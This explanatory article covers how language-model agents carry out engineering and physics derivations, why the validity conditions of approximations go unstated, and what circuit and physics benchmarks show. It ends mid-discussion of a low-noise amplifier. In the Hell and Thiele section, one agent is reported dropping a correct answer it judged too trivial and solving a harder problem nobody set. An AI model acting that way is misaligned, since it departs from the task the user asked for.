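# How language-model agents carry out expert technical derivations, and how their assumptions can be checked

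## What an expert derivation leaves unstated

In engineering and physics, a derivation is a chain of steps from starting equations to a usable formula or design rule. The starting equations are often too long to be very useful as they stand, so the person doing the derivation drops small terms, treats fast and slow effects separately, and replaces real parts with simple ideal ones. An approximation replaces an expression with a simpler one that stays close to it, and its validity condition is the inequality or circumstance that keeps the two close.

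Experts seldom write down the conditions under which a formula holds. This does little harm when the people using the formula already know those conditions. When the conditions aren't met, the answer can be several times too large or too small even if every line of the algebra is correct.

The habit of leaving choices unstated matters more now that language models do derivations too. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including mathematics and computer code. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can run tools, such as a Python program or a simulator (software that computes numerically how a system behaves). An agent can produce pages of algebra in minutes. Someone then has to decide whether to build what the algebra describes, and the choices that matter most may not appear in those pages.

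### A two-stage amplifier

*LLM-Assisted Op-Amp Behavioral-Level Design via Agentic Human-Mimicking Reasoning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called White-Op that designs operational amplifiers. One of its circuits is small enough to follow by hand with a few ideas from electronics.

An operational amplifier turns a small voltage into a much larger one. Designers usually use feedback, which returns some of the output to the input to hold the gain steady. The amplifier's behaviour depends on frequency because every node in the circuit has some capacitance that takes time to charge. The transfer function H(s) describes this dependence as the ratio of output to input, where s is a complex variable standing for frequency. For these circuits, H(s) is one polynomial divided by another. The roots of the denominator are the poles, and the roots of the numerator are the zeros.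 Above the frequency of a pole, the gain falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in frequency, and the pole adds up to 90 degrees to the output's lag behind the input. A zero has the opposite effect on gain, but it can either reduce the lag or add to it, depending on the sign of the root.

In a feedback circuit, a signal that lags by half a cycle (180 degrees) reinforces the disturbance it should cancel, and if the gain is still one or more, the circuit oscillates. Designers therefore check the lag at the frequency where the gain has fallen to one, called the gain-bandwidth (GBW). The phase margin is 180 degrees minus this lag, so an amplifier with 135 degrees of lag at that frequency has a phase margin of 45 degrees.

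Each stage of the two-stage amplifier turns a voltage into a proportional current, with constants G1 and G2. The first stage drives an internal node and the second drives the load, a capacitance CL. Two nodes give two poles, and left alone these tend to sit close enough together that the lag nears 180 degrees while there is still plenty of gain. The standard cure is a compensation capacitor, Cm, connected from the output back to the internal node. It pushes the lower pole down in frequency and the upper pole up. The version that Chen and colleagues use also has a path straight from input to output, which moves the zero. Its transfer function has the form

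H(s) = (a1·s + a0) / (b2·s² + b1·s + b0).

This looks compact only because the letters stand for longer expressions. Multiplied out in terms of the circuit's parts, b1 alone is a sum of nine products.

### The separated-poles approximation

The poles are the roots of b2·s² + b1·s + b0 = 0, and the school formula gives them exactly:

s = [−b1 ± √(b1² − 4·b0·b2)] / (2·b2).

With nine products in place of b1, that expression is no use to a designer who wants to know which capacitor to enlarge. There is a well-known shortcut. Suppose both roots are real and negative, and write them as −r1 and −r2, with r1 the smaller in size. Multiplying out b2·(s + r1)·(s + r2) and matching coefficients gives

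b1/b2 = r1 + r2 and b0/b1 = r1·r2 / (r1 + r2).

If r2 is much larger than r1, the sum r1 + r2 is nearly r2. Then b1/b2 is close to r2 and b0/b1 is close to r1, so the roots are near −b1/b2 and −b0/b1, expressions that contain no square root.

Textbooks and designers usually state the condition that the roots are far apart as b1² ≫ 4·b0·b2. The two are equivalent because b1²/(b0·b2) equals r2/r1 + 2 + r1/r2, which is large only when the roots are far apart. The matching also shows that the shortcut overestimates r2 by the fraction r1/r2 and underestimates r1 by the fraction r1/(r1 + r2).

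| Equation | b1² divided by 4·b0·b2 | Exact roots | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² + 11s + 10 = 0 | 3.0 | −1 and −10 | −0.91 and −11 |
| s² + 101s + 100 = 0 | 25.5 | −1 and −100 | −0.99 and −101 |
| s² + 2s + 10 = 0 | 0.1 | −1 ± 3j | −5 and −2 |

The sign ≫ doesn't specify how large a ratio must be, and the table shows that this depends on how much error a designer can accept. A ratio of 3 is enough for errors of 10%, but keeping errors to 1% requires a ratio of about 25.

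When b1² drops below 4·b0·b2, the quantity under the square root turns negative and the roots become a complex pair (j is the square root of −1), so the circuit's response rings. The shortcut still returns two plausible real numbers, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that they are wrong. In the last row, the root that is supposed to be smaller comes out larger. A designer who notices the change can describe the pair by its natural frequency, √(b0/b2), and its damping ratio, b1/(2√(b0·b2)), here about 3.2 and 0.32.

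Some teaching material states the condition. Colorado State University's *Switch Mode Converter Transfer Functions*, a set of power electronics lecture notes, gives the shortcut with its inequality and extends it to higher-degree polynomials, where each successive ratio of coefficients must be much smaller than the one before. If one pair breaks the order, the student keeps those two roots together as a quadratic and factors out the rest. For a fourth-order filter in the notes, the ratios are about 11 milliseconds, 31 microseconds, 991 microseconds and 0.24 microseconds. The middle two are out of order, so their roots stay together. Multiplying the factors back out reproduces three of the four coefficients to within 1% and the other to about 10%.

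### The gain-bandwidth formula and its missing condition

The separated poles give a formula for GBW. At low frequency the amplifier's gain is a0/b0. Above the lower pole, at b0/b1, gain falls in inverse proportion to frequency, so it should reach one at a frequency of (a0/b0)·(b0/b1) = a0/b1. Since a0 is close to G1·G2 and b1 is close to G2·Cm, G2 cancels and GBW is about G1/Cm in radians per second, or G1/(2π·Cm) in hertz.

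The result is attractively simple, with only one stage and one capacitor. It holds only if the gain falls to one before the second pole takes effect, an assumption that doesn't appear in the algebra.

An amplifier with a low-frequency gain of 1,000 might have poles at 1 and 100 radians per second, as in the table's second row, where the shortcut is accurate to 1%. The formula a0/b1 then gives a GBW of 990. But above 100 radians per second the gain falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in frequency, so it reaches one at about 308, where the phase margin is only 18 degrees. With poles at 1 and 10, the formula gives 909, but the gain reaches one at about 100, where the phase margin is 6 degrees and the amplifier is close to oscillating. With poles at 1 and 2,000, the formula gives 1,000 and the gain reaches one at 910, with a comfortable phase margin of 66 degrees.

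The GBW formula thus requires more than well-separated poles. It is usable only if the upper pole exceeds the lower one by a factor of roughly the full low-frequency gain, which here is 1,000. A derivation that recorded only that the poles are far apart could pass any check of its algebra and still produce a bad amplifier.

### Why the conditions go missing

In *Grading the Unspoken*, a study of reasoning in quantum field theory and string theory, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define tacit knowledge as knowledge that guides reasoning but is rarely made explicit. They suggest that papers leave steps out because experts find them self-evident or because the steps are hard to state cleanly in formal terms. By extension, a tacit judgement is a choice an expert makes without stating it.

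Such choices are a large part of technical work. In an OECD chapter on assessing problem-solving, Wieman and Price report that interviews with more than 50 experts in science, medicine and engineering revealed 29 recurring decisions. These include which mental model to apply, which approximations are appropriate and, later, whether the assumptions still hold. The researchers counted both the decisions people stated and those they only implied by doing one thing rather than another. Recognizing where someone had made a choice took a high level of expertise in the field.

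People doing quick estimates often don't check whether their assumptions hold, or at least don't mention it. *Characterizing Back-of-the-envelope Problem-solving in Engineering* (Murillo-Gonzalez and Burkholder, 2022) reports interviews with 11 engineers about rough calculations at work. All 11 used approximations and judged whether the final answer was good, but only three described checking that their assumptions were appropriate. In an earlier study by the same group, seven of nine physicists did. The paper's explanation is that the engineers mostly reuse models of systems they know well, and one engineer remarked that new systems are more prone to errors. The sample is tiny and came from the researchers' own contacts. The engineers were also recalling their work, not doing it, so some may have checked their assumptions without saying so. Familiarity with a system is a decent substitute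 for writing down when a formula applies, as long as the person using the formula has that familiarity.

Biologists have the same habit. *The art of modeling gene regulatory circuits* (2024) criticizes researchers for very often treating their assumptions as obvious and leaving them out, both when explaining a model and when interpreting its results. It recommends writing down every assumption, including those the modeller knows to be false.

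Teaching does little to fill the gap. Wieman (2022), in *How to become a successful physicist*, observes that lectures present the outcomes of decisions, usually without students realising that any decision was made, and that typical homework calls for only two or three of the 29 decisions. Language models learn from text, and much technical text presumably leaves out the same decisions.

### What kinds of judgement they are

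The most familiar judgement is which terms are negligible. Replacing the nine products in b1 with the single product G2·Cm assumes that the other eight are small for the given component values. One of the eight grows with the load capacitance, so it is no longer negligible when that capacitance is large enough.

Another unstated assumption is the regime, meaning which of several kinds of behaviour the system shows. Real poles and complex poles, for example, are different regimes of the same quadratic. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, give the example of replacing sin θ with θ for small angles. The error is about 0.2% at 0.1 radian and 19% at 1 radian. They also discuss perturbation theory, which starts from a quantum system that physicists can solve exactly and adds the effect of a small disturbance. The formula for the first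 correction to an energy level is a single line, but it is valid only if the disturbance couples any two states by much less than the gap between their energies. The formula can therefore fail even for a weak disturbance if two levels nearly coincide.

Whether a model is adequate is a separate question, because its equations may omit something important. Modellers of gene circuits commonly assume that a circuit acts in isolation, although biological molecules interact with many others. Murillo-Gonzalez and Burkholder interviewed engineers, one of whom wanted to know whether water could replace a jackhammer for clearing hardened salt out of a 50-gallon reactor. He estimated that he would need about 10,000 gallons, assuming that everything dissolved perfectly. The estimate left out the acidity of the used water, which would make it hazardous waste at $6 a gallon. He then tried neutralising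 it with baking soda, but the method still cost more than the jackhammer.

Mistakes about conventions are more mundane but no less damaging. Leaving the 2π out of the GBW formula makes the answer wrong by a factor of 6.3. Chen and colleagues use a1 for a coefficient in the numerator of a transfer function, while Colorado State University uses it for one in the denominator. Lu and colleagues describe physicists using the letter H both for the energy function of a set of spins and for the same function rewritten in terms of particles, where different rules of algebra apply. A close colleague would know which meaning is intended.

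Finally, someone has to decide how much phase margin is safe. Colorado State University teaches students that a conservative designer leaves 76 degrees, an average one 60 and a poor one 10. Chen and colleagues accept anything from 45 to 90. These numbers come from experience, not derivation. They reflect how far real circuits stray from their equations and how serious the consequences are.

### Approximation error and model error

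Checking a derivation means establishing separately that each step follows from what came before, that the condition behind the step holds over the whole range of values where someone will use the result, and that the starting model fits the real system. Algebra can show that a step follows. Whether its condition holds depends on numbers, such as the component values a designer chooses. Showing that the model fits the system requires evidence from outside the equations, either a measurement or a more detailed model that people already have grounds to trust.

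Using an approximation where its condition fails produces approximation error, which means the simplified equations no longer agree with the full ones. Model error is the gap between the full equations and the system they are supposed to describe. People who build large computer simulations make a similar distinction between verification and validation. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines verification as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of a mathematical model. It adds that checking a solution's accuracy is useful only for a specified quantity of interest, since the same solution can be accurate for one quantity and poor for another.

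The amplifier designs show both errors, one much larger than the other. Circuit designers work at a behavioural level, where each stage is an ideal block with a few stray resistances and capacitances, and at a transistor level, with detailed models of real devices. Chen and colleagues ran White-Op ten times on each of nine amplifier circuits, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro (preview version). The simplified formulas differed from behavioural-level simulation by 8.52% on average. Between the behavioural and transistor levels, the average difference ranged from 55% to 94%, depending on the circuit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simple model, which includes a transistor's gate-to-source capacitance but omits its gate-to-drain and drain-to-body capacitances. The comparison is a little unfair to the simple model, because the 8.52% excludes power consumption, which the simplified formulas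 and the behavioural simulation compute in the same way. Power more than doubled at the transistor level in eight of the nine circuits, which accounts for much of the larger difference.

For the two-stage amplifier with the extra path, the formulas predicted an average GBW of 1.22 MHz, but the average was 1.04 MHz in behavioural simulation and 0.61 MHz in transistor-level simulation. Average phase margin changed little, at 60, 64 and 62 degrees respectively, although averages over ten designs can hide larger errors that cancel. The simple model could have been good enough for a designer who cared only about stability, but not for one who needed 1 MHz of bandwidth. Restoring all eight of the products dropped from b1 would not change the fall from 1.04 to 0.61 MHz, because the missing capacitances were never in the equations.

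## How well models do the algebra and the approximations they are asked for

A circuit's transfer function can be derived exactly by algebra. For the two-stage amplifier, this gives the nine products in b1, and a designer needs judgement only to decide which of them to drop. Language models have become very good at exact derivation, at least in physics. The evidence on how well they approximate is older and harder to interpret.

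### Transfer functions from circuit diagrams

*CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, September 2025) tested eight models on about 8,000 circuit problems. Nearly 3,000 came from textbooks, university courses and websites. A program generated the rest, either by placing components at random on a grid or by joining blocks into feedback systems, so the models could not simply recall the answers. For the generated problems, the models saw a picture of the circuit and had to return a formula. The researchers compared it with an exact reference using SymPy, a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly).

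| Model | Textbook problems, multiple choice | Textbook problems, open-ended | Generated circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 70% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 23% | 5% |

Akbari and colleagues conclude that the models relied on remembered patterns, since their scores fell sharply on new circuits. That probably explains part of the drop, but the generated problems also required a complete formula, while the open-ended textbook problems needed only a number or a short answer, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38% on transfer-function problems from both sources combined.

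The researchers then split 100 of Gemini's transfer-function attempts into steps. The steps are simple for a resistor R in series with a capacitor C, with the output taken across the capacitor. Each component has an impedance, which is like a resistance that depends on frequency. The resistor's impedance is R and the capacitor's is 1/(sC), so the total impedance is R + 1/(sC) and the impedance at the output is 1/(sC). The transfer function is the impedance at the output divided by the total impedance, which simplifies to 1/(1 + sRC).

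Gemini identified the components correctly in 97 attempts and gave them the right impedances in 95. It found the total impedance in 81 attempts according to the paper's table, but 55 according to its text. It found the output impedance in only 8 but got the final transfer function right in 55, so at least 47 attempts reached the correct function without the correct output impedance. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes took a different route from the one a person would take. The transfer function can be found without calculating an output impedance, for example by writing an equation for the current at each node. The 8% figure therefore reflects the researchers' choice of steps as well as the model's algebra. These 100 problems were also easier than the full set.

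Some of the answers that lost marks may have been right. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the voltage at a node in a resistor circuit. Gemini's formula matches the reference except for a factor of 1/s, which belongs there only if the voltage source switches on as a sudden step, and the question doesn't mention a step. In a second example, another model's answer differs from the reference by the same factor. Two examples don't show how common the problem was, but experts leave this sort of convention unstated, as the people who set this test did.

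Some evidence suggests that algebra was an obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4 derived 29% of the transfer functions when each block in the diagram contained a single letter such as G1, but 8% when the blocks contained full expressions such as 10/(s + 5). GPT-4o, however, did better with full expressions, going from 2% to 10%. All the models were also limited to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, which is tight for a long derivation.

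Roy (2026), in *CAPER*, still cites the CircuitSense scores as evidence that language models struggle with feedback circuits. Roy's own experiment tested CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, on loops of twelve transistor stages. The feedback in such a loop is negative if an odd number of stages invert the signal. Roy could tell with 100% accuracy from the model's internal activity whether each stage inverted the signal, but a prediction for the whole loop was no better than chance, so the model represented the parts without combining them. This result is weak evidence about a current model that can count the inversions in writing before it answers.

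Benchmark scores go out of date quickly. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), scores on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, and Claude Fable had reached 90% by summer 2026. The CircuitSense results are best read as a record of how models performed in 2025 when working from a picture, without tools and in limited space.

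### Quantum field theory

A test of exact derivation in October 2026 produced very different results. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe elementary particles. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions, and each has a single formula as its answer. Twelve models scored above 95%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75.

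| Model and release date | Confirmed by SymPy | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, September 2026 | 68.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 72.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview), December 2025 | 80.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 73.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 44.0% | 57.3% |

The two columns come from marking in two stages. SymPy first checks whether the model's formula and the reference are algebraically equal. A correct answer can fail this check because it uses a different convention from the reference, or because SymPy can't simplify the difference to zero. If an answer fails, another model, Claude Opus 5, reads it alongside a worked solution and decides whether it is equivalent to the reference. It accepts rearranged formulas but rejects a different quantity, even one that is easy to convert, such as m² when the problem asked for m.

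GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score depends heavily on the judge, because SymPy confirmed 51 of the model's answers and the judge, Claude Opus 5, accepted the other 24. Three experts in quantum field theory checked the judge by marking 60 responses from 15 models, and its verdicts on correctness agreed with theirs 98% of the time. That agreement supports the overall level of the scores, but it does not settle the ranking at the top, where one problem is worth 1.3 percentage points. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts who re-marked leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations, with models scoring close to the maximum.

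QFT-Bench is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can carry out long exact derivations. Even Gemini 3 Flash, from the same generation as the model behind White-Op, missed only one problem. QFT-Bench differs from CircuitSense in more than difficulty, though, because its problems were in text rather than pictures and models could use up to 65,536 tokens to answer.

### When a familiar formula replaces the right one

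Liu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four types, again using Claude Opus 5. The table compares the higher-scoring half of the models with the others.

| Type of error | Higher-scoring half | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23% | 47% |
| Calculation | 22% | 19% |
| Strong-prior | 23% | 13% |
| Instruction-following | 32% | 21% |

In a conceptual error, the model applies the wrong physics or method. For example, when counting lines in a type of diagram where each internal line connects two points, GPT-5.6 Luna counted each internal line once instead of twice. It had just done the same count correctly for another kind of line, so one could equally call this a slip. In a calculation error, the model chooses the right method but makes a mistake carrying it out. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, read a particle's mass off an equation without first rescaling the field to its standard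 form, and got a squared mass twice the correct value.

Instruction-following errors make up almost a third of the stronger models' failures, and they can be trivial. Claude Sonnet 5 found both solutions to one problem but got no credit because it didn't put them in the box that the prompt required. Some of the stronger models are therefore better at physics than their scores suggest.

Strong-prior errors, in which a model uses a familiar formula or convention instead of the one specified in the problem, matter most for engineering. In one problem, the task was to derive the conserved quantity for a defined symmetry transformation. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, derived the correct expression, then multiplied it by a constant so that one term would match the usual definition of electric charge. The problem had already fixed the scale, so the extra constant made the answer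 wrong. Other models flipped a sign to match the textbook version of a result.

The same tendency is often useful, because the most common convention is a good guess when a question doesn't specify one. It does harm when the case is unusual, and it's hard to spot because the answer looks familiar. For example, an engineer who asks for the gain-bandwidth of an unusual amplifier might get the standard G1/Cm.

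The table shows shares of wrong answers, so a higher share of strong-prior errors doesn't mean that stronger models make more of them overall. The higher-scoring half of the models gave fewer than 80 wrong answers in total, and fewer than 20 of those were strong-prior errors. Liu and colleagues also examined whether the models' written reasoning supports their correct answers.

### Longer derivations with computer algebra

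An agent can pass its algebra to software, which removes most sign and factor errors. Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, connected Claude Opus 4.6 to Maple, a computer algebra system, and gave it nine problems about modified theories of gravity. The model had to work out which parts of a small ripple in space and matter can move independently. Physicists have a general method for this, but the details vary between theories. Eight of the nine problems used a recently introduced theory, so there was no published solution to recall.

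With ten worked examples in its prompt, the agent solved five problems. With three broadly chosen examples, it also solved five, though not the same five. It solved seven after Hell and Thiele replaced one example with another aimed at the mistakes they had seen and added some advice. With a written description of the recipe and no examples, it solved three. Each problem was run only once per prompt, so a difference of one or two could be chance, but examples clearly helped. Hell and Thiele rate the agent's ability as similar to that of a first-year graduate student.

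The most common serious mistake was to simplify an equation while forgetting a constraint that went with it. Maple couldn't prevent this, because it correctly carried out whatever step it was given. In one case the agent solved a problem correctly, decided that the answer was too trivial, and then solved a harder problem that nobody had set. Both mistakes were in deciding what to calculate, which becomes harder when the task allows some terms to be dropped.

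### Dominant balance, step by step

A standard way to decide which terms to drop is dominant balance. If most terms in an equation are small, the large ones must nearly cancel each other. So the method is to guess which two terms are large, solve the equation with only those two, and then check that the dropped terms really are small at the solution. Fan, Martinson and colleagues (2024), in *HARDMATH*, work through this example, in which ε is a small positive number:

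εx⁶ − x⁵ + 1 = 0.

Sixth-degree polynomials have no general root formula like the quadratic formula, but there are only three ways to choose two of three terms.

Keeping the first two gives εx⁶ = x⁵, so x = 1/ε. At this value each of the two terms has size 1/ε⁵, which is enormous when ε is small, and the dropped term is only 1. The guess is consistent and gives one root. (The shortened equation also has x = 0 as a solution, but there the dropped term is the largest of the three, so it doesn't count.)

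Keeping the last two terms gives x⁵ = 1. Its five solutions are x = 1 and four complex numbers that also have size 1. The dropped term, εx⁶, has size ε, so this guess is consistent too.

The remaining choice is εx⁶ = −1, which gives six complex solutions of size ε^(−1/6). The two terms that were kept have size 1, but the dropped x⁵ has size ε^(−5/6), which is larger than 1 whenever ε is less than 1. This contradicts the assumption that x⁵ is small enough to drop, so all six candidates are invalid. The first two choices, which gave one root and five roots, already account for all six roots of the sixth-degree polynomial.

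Putting in ε = 0.01 makes the comparison concrete.

| Terms kept | Candidate roots | Size of terms kept | Size of term dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| εx⁶ and −x⁵ | x = 100 | 10,000,000,000 | 1 | one valid root |
| −x⁵ and 1 | x = 1 and four complex roots of size 1 | 1 | 0.01 | five valid roots |
| εx⁶ and 1 | six complex roots of size 2.15 | 1 | 46 | no valid roots |

The exact real roots are 99.99999999 and 1.0020, and the approximations to the four complex roots are also accurate to within about 0.2%. When ε is very large, only the third choice is consistent, and it gives all six roots.

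The separated-poles shortcut for the amplifier is the same method applied to b2·s² + b1·s + b0 = 0. Keeping the first two terms gives the upper pole, keeping the last two gives the lower one, and checking the dropped term gives the condition that the poles are far apart. The shortcut also breaks down in the same way. When ε rises above about 0.58, the two real roots of Fan and colleagues' equation merge and become a complex pair, but the approximate formulas still give the real numbers 1/ε and 1.

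### HARDMath

Fan and colleagues built HARDMath from problems of this kind, modelled on a graduate course at Harvard. It has 1,466 problems on roots, integrals, differential equations and reducing the number of parameters in an equation. A program generated all but 40 of the problems and their solutions. The researchers kept a problem only if its approximate solution was within 10% of a numerical one. They used 366 problems for the main test. They checked final answers automatically, and for most problem types GPT-4o also gave partial credit for the steps.

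GPT-4 scored 14% with no worked examples in its prompt and 44% with five. With the same change, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, went from 30% to 62%. Differential equations were the hardest, with a best score of 22% for GPT-4 and 31% for o1-mini.

GPT-4 made different root-finding errors when it was given examples. Without them, it most often set up the balance wrongly by considering only the leading term. With five examples, it usually set up a correct balance but then missed another balance or failed to calculate complex roots. For εx⁸ + x⁴ − 1 with small ε, one response gave the four roots of size 1 but missed the four of size ε^(−1/4). Counting the roots would have exposed the error, since an eighth-degree polynomial has eight.

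People make mistakes with balances too, and the HARDMath paper appears to contain one. It estimates the area under the curve 1/(ε + 2x⁶ + 2x⁹ + 5x¹¹ + 5x¹³) as a height multiplied by a width. The height is 1/ε, and the width is the value of x at which the polynomial equals ε, where the curve has fallen to half its height. When ε is large, the x¹³ term dominates, so the width is (ε/5)^(1/13) and the area is about 0.88/ε^0.92. The paper's final formula is 0.76/ε^0.83, which matches taking a sixth root instead of a thirteenth. At ε = 1,000,000, it is about three times too large. The numerical check should have rejected such a solution, so the mistake may be in the paper rather than the dataset.

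### HARDMath2

*HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a later, harder and more varied set of 211 problems, which students and staff on a Harvard graduate course wrote or adapted from textbooks. Each week, every student had to produce at least one problem that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong. Students supported their solutions with numerical calculations, and other students checked their work. Many of the problems involve boundary layers, which are thin regions where a solution changes quickly. A boundary layer needs its own approximation, which is then joined to a different one for the rest of the range.

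In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking had the highest score, 60%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58% and OpenAI's o3 at 53%. Models that didn't reason at length before answering did far worse. GPT-4o scored 4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 9%, though the latter's low score was almost guaranteed because the students had selected problems to make it fail. On boundary layers, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored 78%. No model exceeded 45% on nonlinear partial differential equations.

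One of the three reliable ways the students found to cause errors was to disguise a well-known equation. They took a standard equation for a population spreading as a moving front and added a term that amounts to watching the front from a moving position. The equation fixes the front's speed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a speed that made a term in its working disappear. For the front shape the model then proposed, the added term exactly cancels the motion, so the front stands still.

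Another trick was to add a complicated expression that equals zero at the correct solution. Models could often solve the original equation, but when the expression was added they guessed new and incorrect kinds of solution.

The third weakness was in applying initial conditions. For x⁴y‴ = y near x = 0, with values given at x = 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right general form but left two constants undetermined. Roggeveen and colleagues count this as a failure, but it is less clear-cut than the others because the general form is accurate only close to x = 0. Using it at x = 1 to find the constants would be a further approximation that needs its own justification.

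The marking has a similar weakness. The grader compares the model's formula with the student's by substituting a random number between one and two for each variable. This is a good test of whether two formulas are identical, but many of these approximations are meant for ε much smaller than one. For example, 1 − ε and 1/(1 + ε) both approximate the same quantity well when ε is small, but at ε = 1.5 they give −0.5 and 0.4. A model could therefore lose the mark for giving a valid approximation in an unexpected form.

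Four older models took both HARDMath2 and QFT-Bench.

| Model | HARDMath2 | QFT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19% | 53% |

Part of this gap comes from HARDMath2's stricter marking and how students chose the problems. Even so, a near-perfect score on QFT-Bench doesn't establish that a model would do equally well on HARDMath2. The newest models very likely score much higher than 60%, but this is an extrapolation from how fast they have improved at other mathematics.

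### What the questions already state

All these tests put the missing assumptions into the question, because each problem needs one correct answer to be marked fairly. Better models don't remove this limitation. HARDMath, for example, states whether ε is small or large. HARDMath2 found that asking only for an expansion left it unclear how many terms a model should give, so its standard prompts specify the limit and the number of terms.

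Many of the textbook problems that Liu and colleagues adapted for QFT-Bench omitted necessary assumptions or left conventions implicit, so the team rewrote those problems to be self-contained. They then ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the drafts, checked its responses for signs of ambiguity, and added whatever was missing. One problem requires a simpler theory in which a heavy particle, the Higgs, no longer appears. The question states the condition that makes it safe to remove the Higgs, which is that it is much heavier than the energies of interest, whereas a physicist doing research would have to notice this without being told.

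Agents can misread problems that are stated in less detail. Several of Hell and Thiele's problems specify a "flat background", which to specialists means empty space that isn't expanding. With each of the three original prompts, the agent took it to mean an expanding universe in at least one problem, and Hell and Thiele had to spell out the meaning in the improved prompt.

In another problem, the agent simplified a theory containing a function f(R) of the curvature R by introducing a new variable χ for R. This is valid only if the second derivative of f isn't zero, because the equation that makes χ equal to R is f″(χ)·(R − χ) = 0. Hell and Thiele noticed that the agent left out this condition. But their marking rules allowed a correct final result to pass even if it overlooked a subtlety, so they counted this problem among the five that the agent solved with that prompt.

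## Whether models supply the judgements experts do not state

Chen and colleagues call White-Op's reasoning "human-mimicking". A model can resemble a human expert by reaching the same answers, following the same steps, or recognising when a method fails. None of these guarantees the others. An agent could reproduce every line of the standard gain-bandwidth derivation and still apply the result to an amplifier whose second pole is too low for the result to hold. It could also use steps that no engineer would use and still reach a correct formula with the correct limits on its use.

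Someone deciding whether to build a circuit most needs to know when a method fails, which is also the hardest thing to test. Benchmarks such as QFT-Bench avoid testing this by stating the assumptions in the question. A few researchers have left the assumptions out of the question, or have graded how well models state them.

### An expert questions Gemini about circuits

*Analog Design Experiments With AI* (Razavi, 2026) proposed a pyramid of five abilities that an AI would need to design analogue circuits competently. Correct analysis is at the bottom. Above it are the intuition to predict how a circuit responds when its parameters change, the ability to design a given circuit to a specification, the ability to choose among many circuits for the same job, and innovation. Razavi, who writes textbooks on the subject, regards intuition as the skill that separates good engineers from "SPICE monkeys",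 a term that refers to the circuit simulator SPICE.

Razavi published two tests in *IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine*. In fall 2025 he tested ChatGPT on basic circuit analysis and found that it had trouble reading some diagrams. In spring 2026 he switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read diagrams much better, and asked it 20 questions, many of them about how a change would affect a circuit. He marked each answer from zero to four. Gemini scored 44 out of 80, or 55%, with full marks on seven questions and zero or one on nine.

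In each of three poor answers, the formula would be right under an assumption that Gemini didn't state and that doesn't hold.

The first concerns a ring oscillator, a loop of three inverters (circuits whose output goes low when their input goes high). No steady arrangement of highs and lows fits an odd loop, so the signal keeps circulating. Razavi asked for the small-signal resistance at the supply terminal, meaning the change in supply voltage divided by the resulting change in current. Gemini answered

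R = (1/3)·(1/gm1 + 1/gm2),

where gm1 and gm2 are the transconductances (output current per volt of input) of the two transistors in each inverter. This describes a ring stuck halfway between high and low, with every transistor acting as a fixed resistor. In a working ring, the capacitance CL at each of the three nodes draws a charge of CL·VDD from the supply once per cycle, where VDD is the supply voltage. At f0 cycles per second, the average current is 3·f0·CL·VDD, so the resistance is about 1/(3·f0·CL).

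Razavi then asked whether the answer would change if the circuit oscillated. Gemini's reply, that the resistance would be much higher because the transistors are off most of the time, was also wrong. One cycle lasts six gate delays, so the resistance is 2·TD/CL, where TD is the delay of one inverter. Since TD is roughly CL times a transistor's on-resistance, the result is about twice that on-resistance, which is not much higher than Gemini's first answer.

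The wording of the first question may have contributed to the mistake. "Small-signal" normally refers to small changes around a steady state, and an oscillating circuit doesn't have one. Razavi's answer also assumes, without saying so, that the frequency stays fixed when the supply voltage changes. Ring oscillators usually run faster on a higher supply voltage. If frequency rose in proportion to voltage, the current would grow with the square of the voltage, and the resistance for slow changes in supply voltage would be half as large.

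The second failure concerns a low-noise amplifier, the first amplifier in a radio receiver. Its input resistance had to stay at 50 ohms to match the source, and Razavi asked how to minimise the noise it adds. Designers measure this with the noise factor, which is 1 for a perfect amplifier. Gemini correctly gave the input resistance as

Rin = (RF + RL) / (1 + gm·RL),

where RF is a feedback resistor, RL is the load resistance and gm is the combined transconductance of the transistors. It advised making RL as large as possible, so that Rin approaches 1/gm. It gave the lowest possible noise factor as 1 + γ, where γ is a constant for how noisy the transistors are.

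The load here is the transistors' own output resistance. It is finite because of channel-length modulation, a slight dependence of a transistor's current on its output voltage that simple derivations neglect. Razavi points out that this effect changes the relation between input resistance and noise, so the noise factor can fall below 1 + γ. Gemini's formula for Rin already contains the reason. Setting Rin equal to the source resistance RS gives

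gm = 1/RS + (RF − RS)/(RS·RL).

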